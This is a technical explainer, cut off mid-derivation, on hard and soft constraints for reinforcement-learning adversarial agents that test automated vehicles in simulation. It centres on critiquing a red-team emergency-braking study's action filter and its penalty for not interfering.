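# Keeping adversarial agents within legal manoeuvres: hard and soft constraints in reinforcement learning

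## Adversarial test agents and the two kinds of constraint

An adversarial test agent is a program that developers train to make another system fail in a simulator, so that they can find the failure before it happens on the road. The system under test is typically the driving policy of an automated vehicle. The adversarial agent controls a neighbouring car, a pedestrian or a traffic light, and receives reward when the tested vehicle crashes or comes close to crashing. Developers train the agent by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards.

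Developers use adversarial agents because dangerous encounters are rare. According to *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), road testing alone cannot supply the evidence for safety validation at a practical scale, so simulation has become central to it. But dangerous encounters are nearly as rare in a simulator full of ordinary traffic, so a person or a program has to search for them.

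One way to build an adversarial test is to search for a fixed sequence of hostile moves. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, show the weakness of this with a chase on a small grid. A pursuer moves three cells up and two to the left, and traps the evader in the top left corner. The same five moves may fail if the players start from other cells, and almost certainly fail if the evader can move two cells at a time. A trained opponent learns a response to every situation, so it can adjust. Qin and colleagues report that their trained adversaries, without retraining, still found failures after the tested controller was changed, which helps developers who revise their software often.

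### Why an unrestricted opponent wins trivially

An adversarial agent that can take every action the simulator can execute will win in ways that teach the developer nothing. In the grid chase, a pursuer with no speed limit jumps onto the evader's cell. On a motorway, a lead car with no rules can reverse into the car behind it. Qin and colleagues call these "trivial violations", and therefore restate the task of testing as finding adversary behaviour that satisfies a given set of constraints and still makes the tested system break its own specification.

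Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, encountered subtler versions of the problem on a simulated two-lane highway. Their adversary could change lane, speed up, slow down or hold its course. The researchers count a cut-in (a lane change that puts the adversary in front of the tested car) as a fair challenge only if the gap leaves the tested car enough room to react. They always label a crash invalid when the adversary swerves into the side of the tested car.

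They then compared several ways of finding valid crashes under the same budget of 4,000 evaluations. An adversary rewarded for every collision did worse than a genetic algorithm, which breeds and mutates fixed sequences of moves and cannot react to the tested car. An adversary whose bonus depended on the crash being valid beat both. Part of that advantage comes from the set-up, because the same rules defined the bonus and determined which crashes counted as valid. Still, the comparison is evidence against expecting an adversary rewarded for any crash to find many valid ones.

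### The decision process and how the agent learns

The mathematical frame is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the world is in a state $s$, for instance the positions and speeds of all the vehicles. The agent picks an action $a$, receives a reward $r$, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is a high expected return,

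$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. From the adversary's side the system under test belongs to the environment: its control logic stays fixed while the adversary trains, and its reactions show up as changes of state. The value $V(s)$ is the return that the policy can expect from state $s$ onwards. The advantage of an action is an estimate of how much better that action is than the policy's average action in the same state.

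Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario*, who set trained cars against an automated vehicle in simulation, build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that improves a policy in small steps. It uses two neural networks, an actor that outputs the action probabilities and a critic that estimates $V$. After a batch of driving, the algorithm computes for each step the surprise $\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, which is positive when the step went better than the critic expected, and adds up present and later surprises with shrinking weights to get the advantage $A_t$. It then makes actions with positive advantage more probable and the others less so. With $\rho_t$ for the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, the quantity to maximise is

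$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\big].$$

Clipping keeps each policy update small. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, making an action that turned out well more than 20% more probable in one update brings no further gain in the objective, so a single chance crash cannot drastically change the policy.

### A budget on the average

Nothing in that machinery knows about traffic law. The standard way to add a rule is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which attaches to each step a cost $c_t$ alongside the reward and sets a budget $d$ on the expected total:

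$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d.$$

To solve it, most methods fold the constraint into the objective. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form, the Lagrangian:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[J(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big].$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty, in units of reward, for each unit of cost. If a policy exceeds the cost limit, the inner minimisation can increase $\lambda$ without bound and drive the policy's value to minus infinity. If the policy stays within the limit, the minimum is $J(\pi)$, the same value it would have without the constraint.

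In practice the algorithm alternates. It improves the policy at the current price, measures the cost $\hat J_C$ that the policy ran up, and then moves the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\big),$$

with a step size $\eta$. The price rises after overspending and falls after underspending. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the same rule with the signs reversed, for rewards that must stay above a floor.

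A budget is easier to choose than a penalty because people can state the behaviour they want. In an account of its 2022 work on computer-controlled characters, the games company Ubisoft describes an agent that learned to cross a map but jumped constantly. Nobody has a good intuition for how large the penalty for a jump should be, so Ubisoft set the cost to 1 when the character jumps and 0 otherwise. The expected total, suitably scaled, is then the probability of jumping, and a designer can ask for 10%.

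When Ubisoft imposed five constraints at once with the ordinary Lagrangian method, the agent became so cautious that it never learned to reach its goal. A test adversary that cautious would obey the rules but expose no faults in the system under test. A constraint that the agent cannot satisfy is worse, because its multiplier keeps growing and destabilises training. Ubisoft addressed these problems by capping the multipliers' relative size and adding a constraint that required some success at the task itself.

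### Permitted actions in each state

The other construction leaves the reward unchanged and restricts which actions the agent can take. For each state $s$, the designer computes a set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ of actions that break no rule, and the agent chooses among those. An action mask does this in software by listing the permitted actions and giving all others probability zero. Hochuli, Miele and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constrained Goal-directed Planar Graph Generation with Grammar-based Reinforcement Learning* that a decision process whose constraints must hold at every step is equivalent to an ordinary MDP with such state-dependent action sets. The designer therefore doesn't have to manage a budget for violations or tune a penalty for them.

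A soft constraint is a rule that the agent can break for a penalty, while a hard constraint cannot be broken because the forbidden action is never available. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes the two by the size of the cost budget. If the budget equals the lowest cost that any trajectory can have, commonly zero, the constraint is hard. If the budget is higher, the constraint is soft, because the agent can then take even very costly actions if it does so rarely enough. Ignoring discounting, a manoeuvre with a cost of 100 fits within a budget of 1 if it occurs once in a hundred episodes.

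In theory, the two kinds of constraint are equivalent when the budget is zero. If costs are never negative and their average is zero, violations have probability zero. The two still differ during training, because a Lagrangian method discourages violations only after the agent has committed some. In *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020) criticise both weighted rewards and Lagrangian methods because neither guarantees that the constraints hold at all times.

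Some constraints fall between hard and soft. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes one in which the total cost of an episode must stay under the limit with probability 1. This rules out disastrous episodes that a good average would hide, but still allows individual violations within an episode. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) treats limits on every step as considerably harder to learn than limits on totals, and notes that designers often use an external filter to enforce them.

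The terms for constraints vary between papers. Hochuli and colleagues use "CMDP" for the version with a constraint on each step. Ubisoft uses "hard constraints" for thresholds that it enforces with Lagrange multipliers, so the character can break them.

A mask also requires more design work than a cost. A simulator can calculate a cost after the agent acts, whereas a mask requires the legality of each action to be determined beforehand. Every state must keep at least one permitted action, and an action that is legal now may lead to a state from which every continuation is illegal. The guarantee also covers only what is on the list. If the map data lack a solid line, the mask lets the car cross there every time, without penalty.

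### An illustration with three actions

The numbers in this example are invented. An adversarial car makes a single decision near the system under test. It can hold its course, which earns an adversarial reward of 0. It can brake hard, which is legal and earns 0.5. Or it can cut in over a solid line, which earns 0.9 but is illegal and carries a cost of 1.

| Restraint | How often the car cuts in | Average adversarial reward, before any price |
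|---|---|---|
| Fixed price below 0.4 | always | 0.9 |
| Fixed price above 0.4 | never | 0.5 |
| Budget of 0.1 violations | 10% of the time | 0.54 |
| Mask | never | 0.5 |

With a fixed penalty $\lambda$, cutting in is worth $0.9-\lambda$ and braking is worth 0.5, so the car prefers to cut in if $\lambda$ is below 0.4 and to brake if it is above. No value of $\lambda$ makes it prefer to cut in only occasionally. A budget instead limits the probability $p$ of cutting in, here to 0.1. If the car brakes the rest of the time, its expected reward is $0.9p+0.5(1-p)=0.5+0.4p$. This grows with $p$, so the best policy cuts in with probability 0.1, for an expected reward of 0.54. The mask removes the cut-in from the available actions, so the car brakes and receives 0.5.

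At a penalty of exactly 0.4, cutting in always, never or one time in ten all score the same, so even the correct penalty fails to pick out the best policy within the budget. This difficulty is general. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses a two-state example to show that the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise, while an ordinary MDP with one combined reward always has a best policy that does not. An agent trained with the right fixed penalty may therefore still learn the wrong behaviour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which an agent must divide its time between regions of a map, and no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that it learns to do so.

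A moving price partly solves this problem. Suppose the car always takes the best action at the current price and brakes when there is a tie, the price starts at zero, and the step size is 0.1. Each round of cutting in costs 1 against a budget of 0.1, so the price rises by 0.09. The car cuts in for five rounds, until the price reaches 0.45, and then switches to braking. Its cost is now below the budget, so the price falls by 0.01 a round until it reaches 0.39 and the car cuts in again. The pattern then repeats with one cut-in every ten rounds, which meets the budget exactly and gives an average reward of 0.54.

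However, the car always holds one of two extreme policies and switches between them as the penalty weight changes, so it never holds a single policy that cuts in 10% of the time. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a more general result. Under fairly mild assumptions, the actions taken over a long run meet the constraints and earn close to the best possible reward, but one cannot stop the procedure at some round and use the current policy as the solution. They therefore keep updating the penalty weight after training and include its current value in the policy's state. A neural policy changes more gradually than the idealised car's and may settle on a mixture, but it may also oscillate. A tester who saves a single copy of the adversary should therefore measure how often that copy breaks the rule.

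### An adversary spends what it is given

In most uses of a CMDP, the budget is a safety margin. A delivery robot with an allowance for bumping into things gains little by using it up, because bumps seldom help with deliveries. For an adversarial agent, illegal manoeuvres are often the most effective ones, and then the agent gives up reward if it uses less than its full allowance. The car in the example goes up to 10% because that maximises its reward.

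The average also doesn't determine when the violations occur. In a ten-decision version of the example, without discounting, a limit of one violation per episode again allows violations in 10% of decisions. If only one of the ten decisions can cause a crash, the best policy crosses the solid line at that decision and respects it at the other nine. The log then shows 90% compliance, but every crash in it began with an illegal cut-in, so none of them are useful to a tester who wanted failures provoked by legal manoeuvres.

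An agent can also use slack from one situation in another. In the two-state example of *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, an agent that starts on the left can gain reward by making a move that counts against the constraint, while one that starts on the right earns credit towards the constraint by staying put. If the agent starts on the left three-quarters of the time, its best policy makes the offending move in a third of those starts. If at most half of its starts are on the left, it can make the move every time it starts there. An adversarial car under an average budget can likewise save its allowance on quiet stretches of road, where an illegal move would gain it nothing, and use it on busy ones.

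The mask removes that opportunity but reduces the reward by 0.04 in the three-action example. Not every rule warrants a mask, because whether a violation is intolerable or merely undesirable depends on what the rule is for.

### Law, physical possibility and human likeness

Rules for adversarial drivers conflate what the law allows, what a vehicle can physically do, and what a human driver would plausibly do. A manoeuvre can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. The pursuer that jumps across the grid breaks no law, but its move is physically impossible, and Qin and colleagues rule it out with a speed limit of one cell per step. A car that crosses a solid line to gain a place breaks the law in a way that is familiar from everyday traffic. A car that changes lane every few seconds, always indicating and with an ample gap, may be legal and well within its physical limits, but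 very few people drive that way.

Safe-distance formulas combine physics with a judgement about who needs protecting. Humeniuk and colleagues compute the required gap from both cars' speeds and braking power, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds for the tested car, and a minimum separation of 5 metres. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and brake equally well, the required gap is 10 metres, compared with 50 metres under the two-second rule for human drivers. A cut-in 12 metres ahead therefore counts as a fair test of a machine with fast reactions, although it would be considered reckless in front of a human driver.

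Whether a constraint should be hard or soft depends partly on the type of rule. Physical limits should be hard, because a crash that no real car could cause has no value as evidence, however rarely it occurs. Human likeness depends more on frequency. People do swerve, tailgate and brake late, and a budget such as Ubisoft's 10% limit on jumping can allow such behaviour "sometimes, but not all the time", though an adversary will concentrate its odd behaviour at the moment of impact. Traffic laws are harder to classify. A tester who wants failures that nobody can blame on the other driver has good reason to mask every illegal action. But automated vehicles will share the road with people who speed and cross solid lines, and masking every violation of the traffic code prevents testers from seeing how the system copes with them.

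Chen and colleagues handle two of the three with a single hard filter, which removes actions that would lead to "traffic rule violations or non-human behaviors". They reserve the soft constraint for a different fault, an adversarial car that obeys the rules but does not challenge the automated vehicle.

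## Red-team vehicles in an emergency-braking scenario, the graph and the action filter

In July 2025 Chen and colleagues at the Beijing Institute of Technology adapted a familiar test of automated driving, in which a car ahead brakes hard. The lead car and other background cars would normally follow the simulator's built-in driver model. In this version, they are trained by reinforcement learning to disrupt the automated vehicle. They act as a red team, a term from security work for a group that attacks its own side's defences to find the weak points.

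The tests run in SUMO, a traffic simulator, in steps of 0.1 seconds. One red-team vehicle interferes in the first version of the scenario and several do in the second. The plotted trajectories include two automated vehicles and two red-team vehicles. Background cars outside the red team use SUMO's default driver model.

### The car under test

The automated vehicle's policy comes from the same group. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Residual Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Safety-Critical Scenarios Decision-Making*, presented it three months earlier. It combines two neural networks. A task policy proposes an action $a^{\text{task}}$ that serves speed, comfort and basic safety. A smaller safety policy, with 27% as many parameters, receives the situation and the proposal and suggests an alternative, $a^{\text{safe}}$. The car then carries out a blend of the two:

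$$a_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,a_t^{\text{task}}+\alpha_t\,a_t^{\text{safe}}.$$

The safety policy's weight, $\alpha_t$, depends on the estimated risk. If the task policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² and the safety policy proposes braking at 4 m/s², the car brakes at 2 m/s² when $\alpha_t$ is 0.6. The correction is soft because the task policy keeps some influence whenever $\alpha_t$ is below 1, and the blend does not forbid dangerous actions outright.

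To estimate the risk, Wang and colleagues add up three terms with fixed weights:

$$\text{risk}(s)=w_1\,\text{TTC}_{\text{norm}}+w_2\,\text{PET}_{\text{norm}}+w_3\sum_k\beta_k\,\mathbb{I}_k.$$

The first term grows as the time to collision (TTC) shrinks. TTC is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speed and course. The second term grows as the post-encroachment time shrinks, which is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and the next one reaching it. The third counts dangerous events, each with its own weight $\beta_k$ for urgency. The risk score also determines how often the training algorithm revisits a stored moment, so it revisits a moment with risk 0.8 four times as often as one with risk 0.2.

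In the emergency-braking scenario, the safety policy earns a reward for steering around the obstacle. The reward rises as the gap closes and as the speed difference grows, and the trained cars learned to change lanes, which requires a free neighbouring lane. Wang and colleagues describe the correct response as braking hard or cooperating with the vehicle to the side and rear, but a red-team vehicle in that position has no reason to cooperate. It may be able to block the lane change just by driving there, which is legal.

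Against ordinary traffic, the policy had no collisions in the emergency-braking scenario, where three other learning algorithms crashed in 31.5% to 48% of runs. It crashed in 1% to 4% of runs in three further scenarios, two with pedestrians and one with a parked car pulling out. The reported reduction in collisions of "up to 92.17%" is a difference in percentage points between the policy's 4% collision rate at a crossing with jaywalkers and the other algorithms' average of 96.17% there. Wang and colleagues also give a convergence theorem, but it concerns the stability of the combined policy and puts no upper limit on the chance of a crash.

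Chen and colleagues put the automated vehicle's collision rate without a red team at 5% and attribute the figure to the earlier paper by Wang and colleagues. But that paper reported 0% for the emergency-braking scenario, and none of its four scenarios had a rate of 5%. The average speed and travel time also differ slightly between the two papers, so the 5% most likely comes from a new run under somewhat different conditions. At either rate, the red team faces a car that usually avoids a collision when the vehicle ahead brakes.

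### The seven-part decision process

Chen and colleagues call their formal model a Constraint Graph Representation Markov Decision Process. It has seven parts, which one can write as

$$(\mathcal{S},\ \mathcal{A},\ P,\ R,\ \gamma,\ \mathcal{C},\ \mathcal{G}).$$

The first five are the states, actions, transition probabilities, reward and discount factor of an ordinary MDP. The red team's reward is nearly the opposite of the automated vehicle's. In the earlier paper, the automated vehicle receives a constant penalty for a collision, and here the red team receives a constant reward for colliding with it.

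The discount factor is 0.9, which is low for steps this short. If a red-team vehicle decides at every simulator step, a reward one second away counts for about 35% of its value and a reward three seconds away for about 4%. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to exploit the next second or two and little incentive to set a trap further ahead. This makes it more important to restrict its actions just before a crash, when an illegal swerve brings the most reward.

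The constraint set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the rules that determine the permitted actions, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$, in each state. Without it, the red team could take any action in any state. The soft constraint, a penalty for failing to interfere, influences the agent's learning without removing any available actions.

The weighted graph $\mathcal{G}$ describes the traffic. Each vehicle is a node, an edge joins two vehicles that affect each other, and the edge's weight is the strength of that effect. The graph gives the agent information about which other vehicles matter, which it would have to work out from a plain list of positions and speeds. It can also accommodate a changing number of vehicles.

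### How information passes between vehicles

The agent receives the graph as three matrices, a design that other researchers had developed for cooperative driving. Dong, Chen and colleagues used it at Purdue University to coordinate lane changes among connected automated vehicles (*A DRL-based Multiagent Cooperative Control Framework for CAV Networks*, 2020). Liu, Li and colleagues brought it to the Beijing institute (*Graph Convolution-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Mixed Traffic Environments*, 2022), and two of them later worked on the red-team study.

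The node feature matrix has one row per vehicle. In Liu and colleagues' version, each row contains the vehicle's speed as a fraction of the maximum, its position along the road, its lane, and its intended direction (left, right or straight).

The adjacency matrix records which vehicles exchange information, with a 1 for a link and a 0 for none. Chen and colleagues derive theirs from four assumptions about communication. A similar set appears in an earlier paper from the group, by Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024), *Multilevel Graph Reinforcement Learning for Consistent Cognitive Decision-making in Heterogeneous Mixed Autonomy*:

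- Connected automated vehicles on adjacent lanes share information if they are within a set distance of each other.
- Human-driven vehicles share nothing among themselves.
- Every connected automated vehicle can share information about the human-driven vehicles within its range.
- Every vehicle shares information with itself, which puts a 1 on the matrix's diagonal.

These assumptions suit a fleet of cooperating cars with radio links. In the red-team scenario, the algorithm controls the adversaries, so comparable links let them share observations. One can block a lane while another brakes, with each receiving the other's position and speed. Both may obey the traffic code, but drivers in two ordinary cars have no such data link, so a pair that coordinates this closely may still fail the human-likeness standard.

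A graph convolution then mixes the rows. Dong and colleagues first pass the features through a small neural network, which gives a matrix $H$, and then compute

$$Z=\sigma\big(\hat D^{-1/2}\hat A\,\hat D^{-1/2}HW+b\big).$$

Here $\hat A$ is the adjacency matrix with each vehicle also linked to itself, and $\hat D$ holds each vehicle's number of links, including that one. $W$ and $b$ are learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Multiplying by $\hat A$ adds the rows of linked vehicles to each vehicle's own row. The two factors with $\hat D$ scale the sum so that a car in dense traffic doesn't end up with far larger numbers than a car on an empty road.

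An invented example with three cars makes this concrete. A red-team vehicle drives at 14 m/s and has links to the automated vehicle, at 16 m/s, and to a background car, at 12 m/s. Those two have no link to each other. Counting self-links, the red-team vehicle has three links and each of the others two. Its new speed entry, before the trained weights act on it, is

$$\frac{14}{3}+\frac{16}{\sqrt{3\cdot 2}}+\frac{12}{\sqrt{3\cdot 2}}\approx 16.1.$$

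This number now summarises the red-team vehicle and its neighbours, so it is no longer any single vehicle's speed. With many features and trained weights, such summaries can reflect a closing gap or a blocked lane. After one round, the automated vehicle's row contains no information from the background car. A second round would bring it in through the red-team vehicle. Dong and colleagues warn against using many rounds, because repeated mixing makes all the rows look alike.

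The third matrix, which Chen and colleagues call the mask matrix, marks which vehicles belong to the red team. It is different from an action mask, the usual meaning of "mask" in reinforcement learning, which lists the permitted actions. The earlier cooperative papers use similar matrices to mark the vehicles that the algorithm controls. Liu and colleagues' "RL-filter matrix" has a 1 for each of these vehicles and a 0 for each human-driven one. Dong and colleagues multiply the output of the graph convolution by such a mask so that only the controlled vehicles' rows reach the part of the network that evaluates actions.

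The mask matrix and a list of permitted actions also differ in size. With five vehicles on the road, two of them in the red team, the mask matrix needs five entries, two of which are 1. A list of permitted actions needs 23 entries for each red-team vehicle, or 46 in total. Without the mask matrix, the program could not identify which cars to steer, but the same manoeuvres would still be illegal.

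### The 23 actions

Each red-team vehicle chooses from 11 levels of acceleration and 13 levels of steering, and can steer only when its acceleration is zero. Zero acceleration with the wheel straight is counted in both sets, so the vehicle has $11+13-1=23$ possible actions. If it could combine any acceleration with any steering level, it would have $11\times 13=143$.

Chen and colleagues' red-team vehicles have a wider choice of actions than the agent in Liu and colleagues' earlier cooperative work. That agent could only change lanes to the left, go straight or change lanes to the right, while a car-following formula called the Intelligent Driver Model controlled its speed. The formula adjusts a car's speed to the gap ahead, so it restrains the driver even without an explicit rule. The red-team vehicles learn to accelerate and brake by themselves, so they lack this restraint and the action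 filter has to make up for its absence.

The ban on steering while braking or accelerating is itself a hard constraint, because the list of actions doesn't include those combinations. An agent therefore cannot swerve across a lane under full braking in a single action. But a constraint on single actions does not necessarily constrain manoeuvres, which are sequences of actions. An agent that decides every tenth of a second could alternate between steering and braking, and over a second its path could come close to a braking swerve.

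A short list also makes filtering easy, because the program can check each of the 23 actions. Chen and colleagues plan to replace the list with continuous control for smoother and more precise driving. The filter would then have to work out the permitted ranges of steering and acceleration in each state, or replace a forbidden choice with the nearest permitted one.

### An illustration: from 23 actions to eight

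Chen and colleagues don't list the rules in their constraint set, so the following illustration and its three rules are invented. The acceleration levels are assumed to run in steps of 1 m/s² from −5 (full braking) to +5 (full acceleration), in line with the study's maximum of 5 m/s². Six of the steering levels are assumed to point left, six right and one straight ahead.

A red-team vehicle drives in the middle of three lanes with the automated vehicle behind it. A solid line separates the red-team vehicle from the left lane, and another car occupies the lane to its right. The red-team vehicle is travelling 0.25 m/s below the speed limit, and the filter checks its speed one step of 0.1 seconds ahead. Accelerating at 2 m/s² would add 0.2 m/s in that time and stay within the limit, while accelerating at 3 m/s² would add 0.3 m/s and exceed it.

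| Invented rule | Fact needed to apply it | Actions removed | Actions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | none | 0 | 23 |
| No steering towards a solid line | the lane marking | 6 to the left | 17 |
| No speeding | own speed and the limit | 3 strongest accelerations | 14 |
| No steering towards an occupied lane | the neighbour's position | 6 to the right | 8 |

The eight remaining actions are five levels of braking, holding the present speed, and two mild accelerations. Only now does the policy choose. In the usual calculation, the program sets the probability of each removed action to zero and divides the others by their sum:

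$$\pi_{\text{filtered}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\pi(b\mid s)}\quad\text{for } a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

Suppose the unfiltered policy strongly favours swerving right and gives the eight permitted actions a combined probability of only 20%, including 10% for full braking. Filtering raises the probability of full braking to 50%. The agent never tries the swerve, so it never receives the reward that a side impact would have brought and cannot learn to seek it, but it can learn when to brake.

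It is harder to decide whether full braking should remain on the list. Some traffic codes forbid drivers to brake sharply without good reason. A fourth rule that removed the three strongest levels of braking would leave five actions, but the scenario would no longer include emergency braking. If the rule allowed sharp braking for a good reason, such as a child on the road, the filter would need information about whether such a reason existed. The action list doesn't include this information, and an adversarial agent brakes because braking increases its reward.

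The steering rules involve a similar choice. A car at 14 m/s that points three degrees to the left moves only about 7 centimetres sideways in a tenth of a second. A filter that checked only whether the car would cross the line within the next step would approve nearly every steering action until the wheels were almost on the line, when the car might be unable to straighten up in time. The invented rule avoids this by forbidding all steering towards the line, but this also rules out harmless corrections within the lane. A more exact filter would have to predict the path over several steps, and the car could still reach states with no legal action.

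### How far the claim of legality holds

According to Chen and colleagues, the framework ensures that the red team complies with safety rules while it keeps disrupting the automated vehicles. The graph in its decision process only supplies information. It can show that a car occupies the right-hand lane, and a rule can use that fact. An agent with the graph but no rules could still drive into the occupied lane, perhaps more effectively, because the graph would give it the other car's exact position.

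The graph also lacks some of the facts that legality depends on. Of the three invented rules, only the one about the occupied lane concerns a relation between vehicles. The other two depend on the solid line and the speed limit, which are properties of the road. A row of speed, position, lane and intention includes neither, so the filter has to get them from the simulator's map. Other rules depend on the past. A minimum interval between lane changes, which would help to exclude behaviour that no human driver shows, requires a record of when the car last changed lanes, and a snapshot of the present traffic doesn't include one. A duty to signal before changing lanes cannot be stated in terms of these actions, because none of the 23 switches on an indicator.

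Like any mask, the action filter guarantees compliance only with the rules on its list, and the reward for collisions will push the agent to exploit any missing rule that helps it cause a crash. An outsider who doesn't have the list cannot tell whether the red team has found such an omission.

The trained red team caused crashes, so the filter permits some actions that can contribute to a collision. These may be what a tester hopes for, such as legal braking to which the automated vehicle reacts badly. They may equally include a late cut-in that an incomplete safe-distance rule let through. A tester can't tell these cases apart from the collision rate, because a crash counts the same in both.

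Chen and colleagues do not report a count of violations, which would be direct evidence of whether the red-team vehicles drove lawfully. Their test results cover collision rate, travel time, average lateral acceleration and average speed, and the last three describe the automated vehicle's motion. The red team's conduct appears only in the plotted trajectories, which show where the cars went but not whether each move was lawful.

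A useful count of violations would need a checker with a different list of rules from the filter's. If both used the same list, the count would always be zero, even when the agent broke a rule missing from that list. A tester could run the checker over the recorded drives and look especially at the last few seconds before each crash. It would also help to know how many of the 23 actions the filter typically removed, since a filter that seldom removed any would hardly have constrained the agent.

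The study has since appeared in the proceedings of the IEEE's intelligent transportation conference of November 2025, with the same claim of compliance in its abstract. Chen and colleagues do not appear to have released their code or published a follow-up, so the rules that decide what a red-team vehicle may do would have to come from them. Liu and colleagues released their code in 2022, so anyone can examine how that earlier program separates controlled vehicles from human-driven ones.

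## Red-team vehicles in an emergency-braking scenario, the penalty for not interfering

A red-team vehicle could satisfy every rule in the action filter without ever interfering with the automated vehicle, which would make it useless for testing. Chen and colleagues therefore penalise the red team when it fails to interfere. Their full algorithm, dual-constrained graph proximal policy optimisation (DC-GPPO), combines this penalty with the filter and the traffic graph.

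### Rewards for danger and costs for passivity

The red team's reward has four terms and its cost has two.

| Term | What it depends on | Effect on the red team |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | a crash between the automated vehicle and a red-team vehicle | constant reward |
| Danger | distance between the automated vehicle and the leading red-team vehicle | reward that varies with distance |
| Speed | change of speed | reward that varies with the change |
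| Comfort | sideways and forward acceleration | lost reward when either is excessive |
| Passivity | failure to respond, for instance to a lane change | constant cost |
| Time to collision | time until the two vehicles would touch | cost that grows with the time |

Chen and colleagues name the quantities in each term but give neither formulas nor weights, so readers can't work out how much close driving equals one crash in the reward. They also don't specify whose comfort counts. If the comfort term measures the red-team vehicle's own acceleration, it discourages violent steering, acting as a mild penalty on inhuman driving, but it also discourages the hard braking that defines the scenario. If it measures the automated vehicle's acceleration, it works against the red team's purpose, because forcing that vehicle to swerve makes its passengers less comfortable.

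The constant cost applies to "inertial interference", the study's name for behaviour that leaves the automated vehicle unchallenged. The study gives one example, in which the automated vehicle changes lanes and the red-team vehicle fails to intervene promptly. Chen and colleagues don't define "promptly" or say whether a red-team vehicle too far away to respond incurs the cost.

### Time to collision and the policy threat zone

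For two cars in the same lane, TTC is the gap $g$ between them divided by the speed at which it closes:

$$\text{TTC}=\frac{g}{v_{\text{behind}}-v_{\text{ahead}}}\quad\text{if } v_{\text{behind}}>v_{\text{ahead}}.$$

Suppose the automated vehicle drives at 16 m/s, 20 metres behind a red-team vehicle at 14 m/s, so the time to collision (TTC) is 10 seconds. The red-team vehicle brakes for one second at 5 m/s², the study's maximum, while the automated vehicle holds its speed. The gap shrinks to 15.5 metres, the closing speed rises to 7 m/s, and the TTC drops to 2.2 seconds. The penalty for not interfering drops too, so the red-team agent has a reason to brake even if the automated vehicle recovers and no crash follows.

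TTC is a poor guide to danger when two cars travel at equal speeds. A red-team vehicle one metre ahead of the automated vehicle, at the same speed, has an infinite TTC, so the program has to cap the cost. Under the distance term, the same position presumably counts as very dangerous. An agent rewarded only for closeness could hold that position and collect the reward indefinitely. The TTC cost stays at its maximum until the agent brakes, which may be one of the main benefits of including it.

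Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, guard against the same loophole in a different kind of program, which learns where to place an adversarial car at the start of a test. The program could earn reward by placing the car near the tested vehicle and letting the two drive in parallel, so they reward closeness only if the adversarial car closes the distance by more than a metre.

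Chen and colleagues combine TTC with the automated vehicle's own reactions in a "policy threat zone". It covers every pair of an automated vehicle $i$ and a red-team vehicle $j$, and contains the situations that meet two conditions:

$$\mathcal{D}=\bigcup_{(i,j)}\big\{(x,y,v,a_i,\theta_i)\ \big|\ \Phi_1(x,y,v),\ \Phi_2(a_i,\theta_i)\big\}.$$

Condition $\Phi_1$ concerns the TTC, which the program computes from positions and speeds. Condition $\Phi_2$ uses the automated vehicle's acceleration $a_i$ and heading $\theta_i$ to detect evasive action. An automated vehicle that is two seconds behind a braking car and begins to steer left would presumably meet both conditions.

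The zone resembles the one that Wang and colleagues built for the car under test, using the same three factors as the car's risk score. The car uses its zone to recognise danger and get away, while the red team uses similar measurements to notice when the car is getting away and counter it.

Chen and colleagues give no thresholds for the two conditions, and the zone does not appear in their formulas for reward and cost. The costs do correspond to the two conditions, since one depends on TTC and the other on how the red team responds to an evasive manoeuvre. The zone therefore probably shapes training through these costs. If so, no experiment in the study separates the zone's effect from that of the costs.

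### From two advantages to one

The algorithm trains one critic, $V_R$, to predict future reward and another, $V_C$, to predict future cost. The surprise and the advantage for reward, $\delta^R_t$ and $A^R_t$, are those of ordinary PPO. The surprise for cost has the same form:

$$\delta^C_t=c_t+\gamma V_C(s_{t+1})-V_C(s_t).$$

Both advantages give a surprise $l$ steps later the weight $(\gamma\kappa)^l$, where $\kappa$ is a decay factor. The algorithm then subtracts the cost advantage, multiplied by $\lambda$, from the reward advantage:

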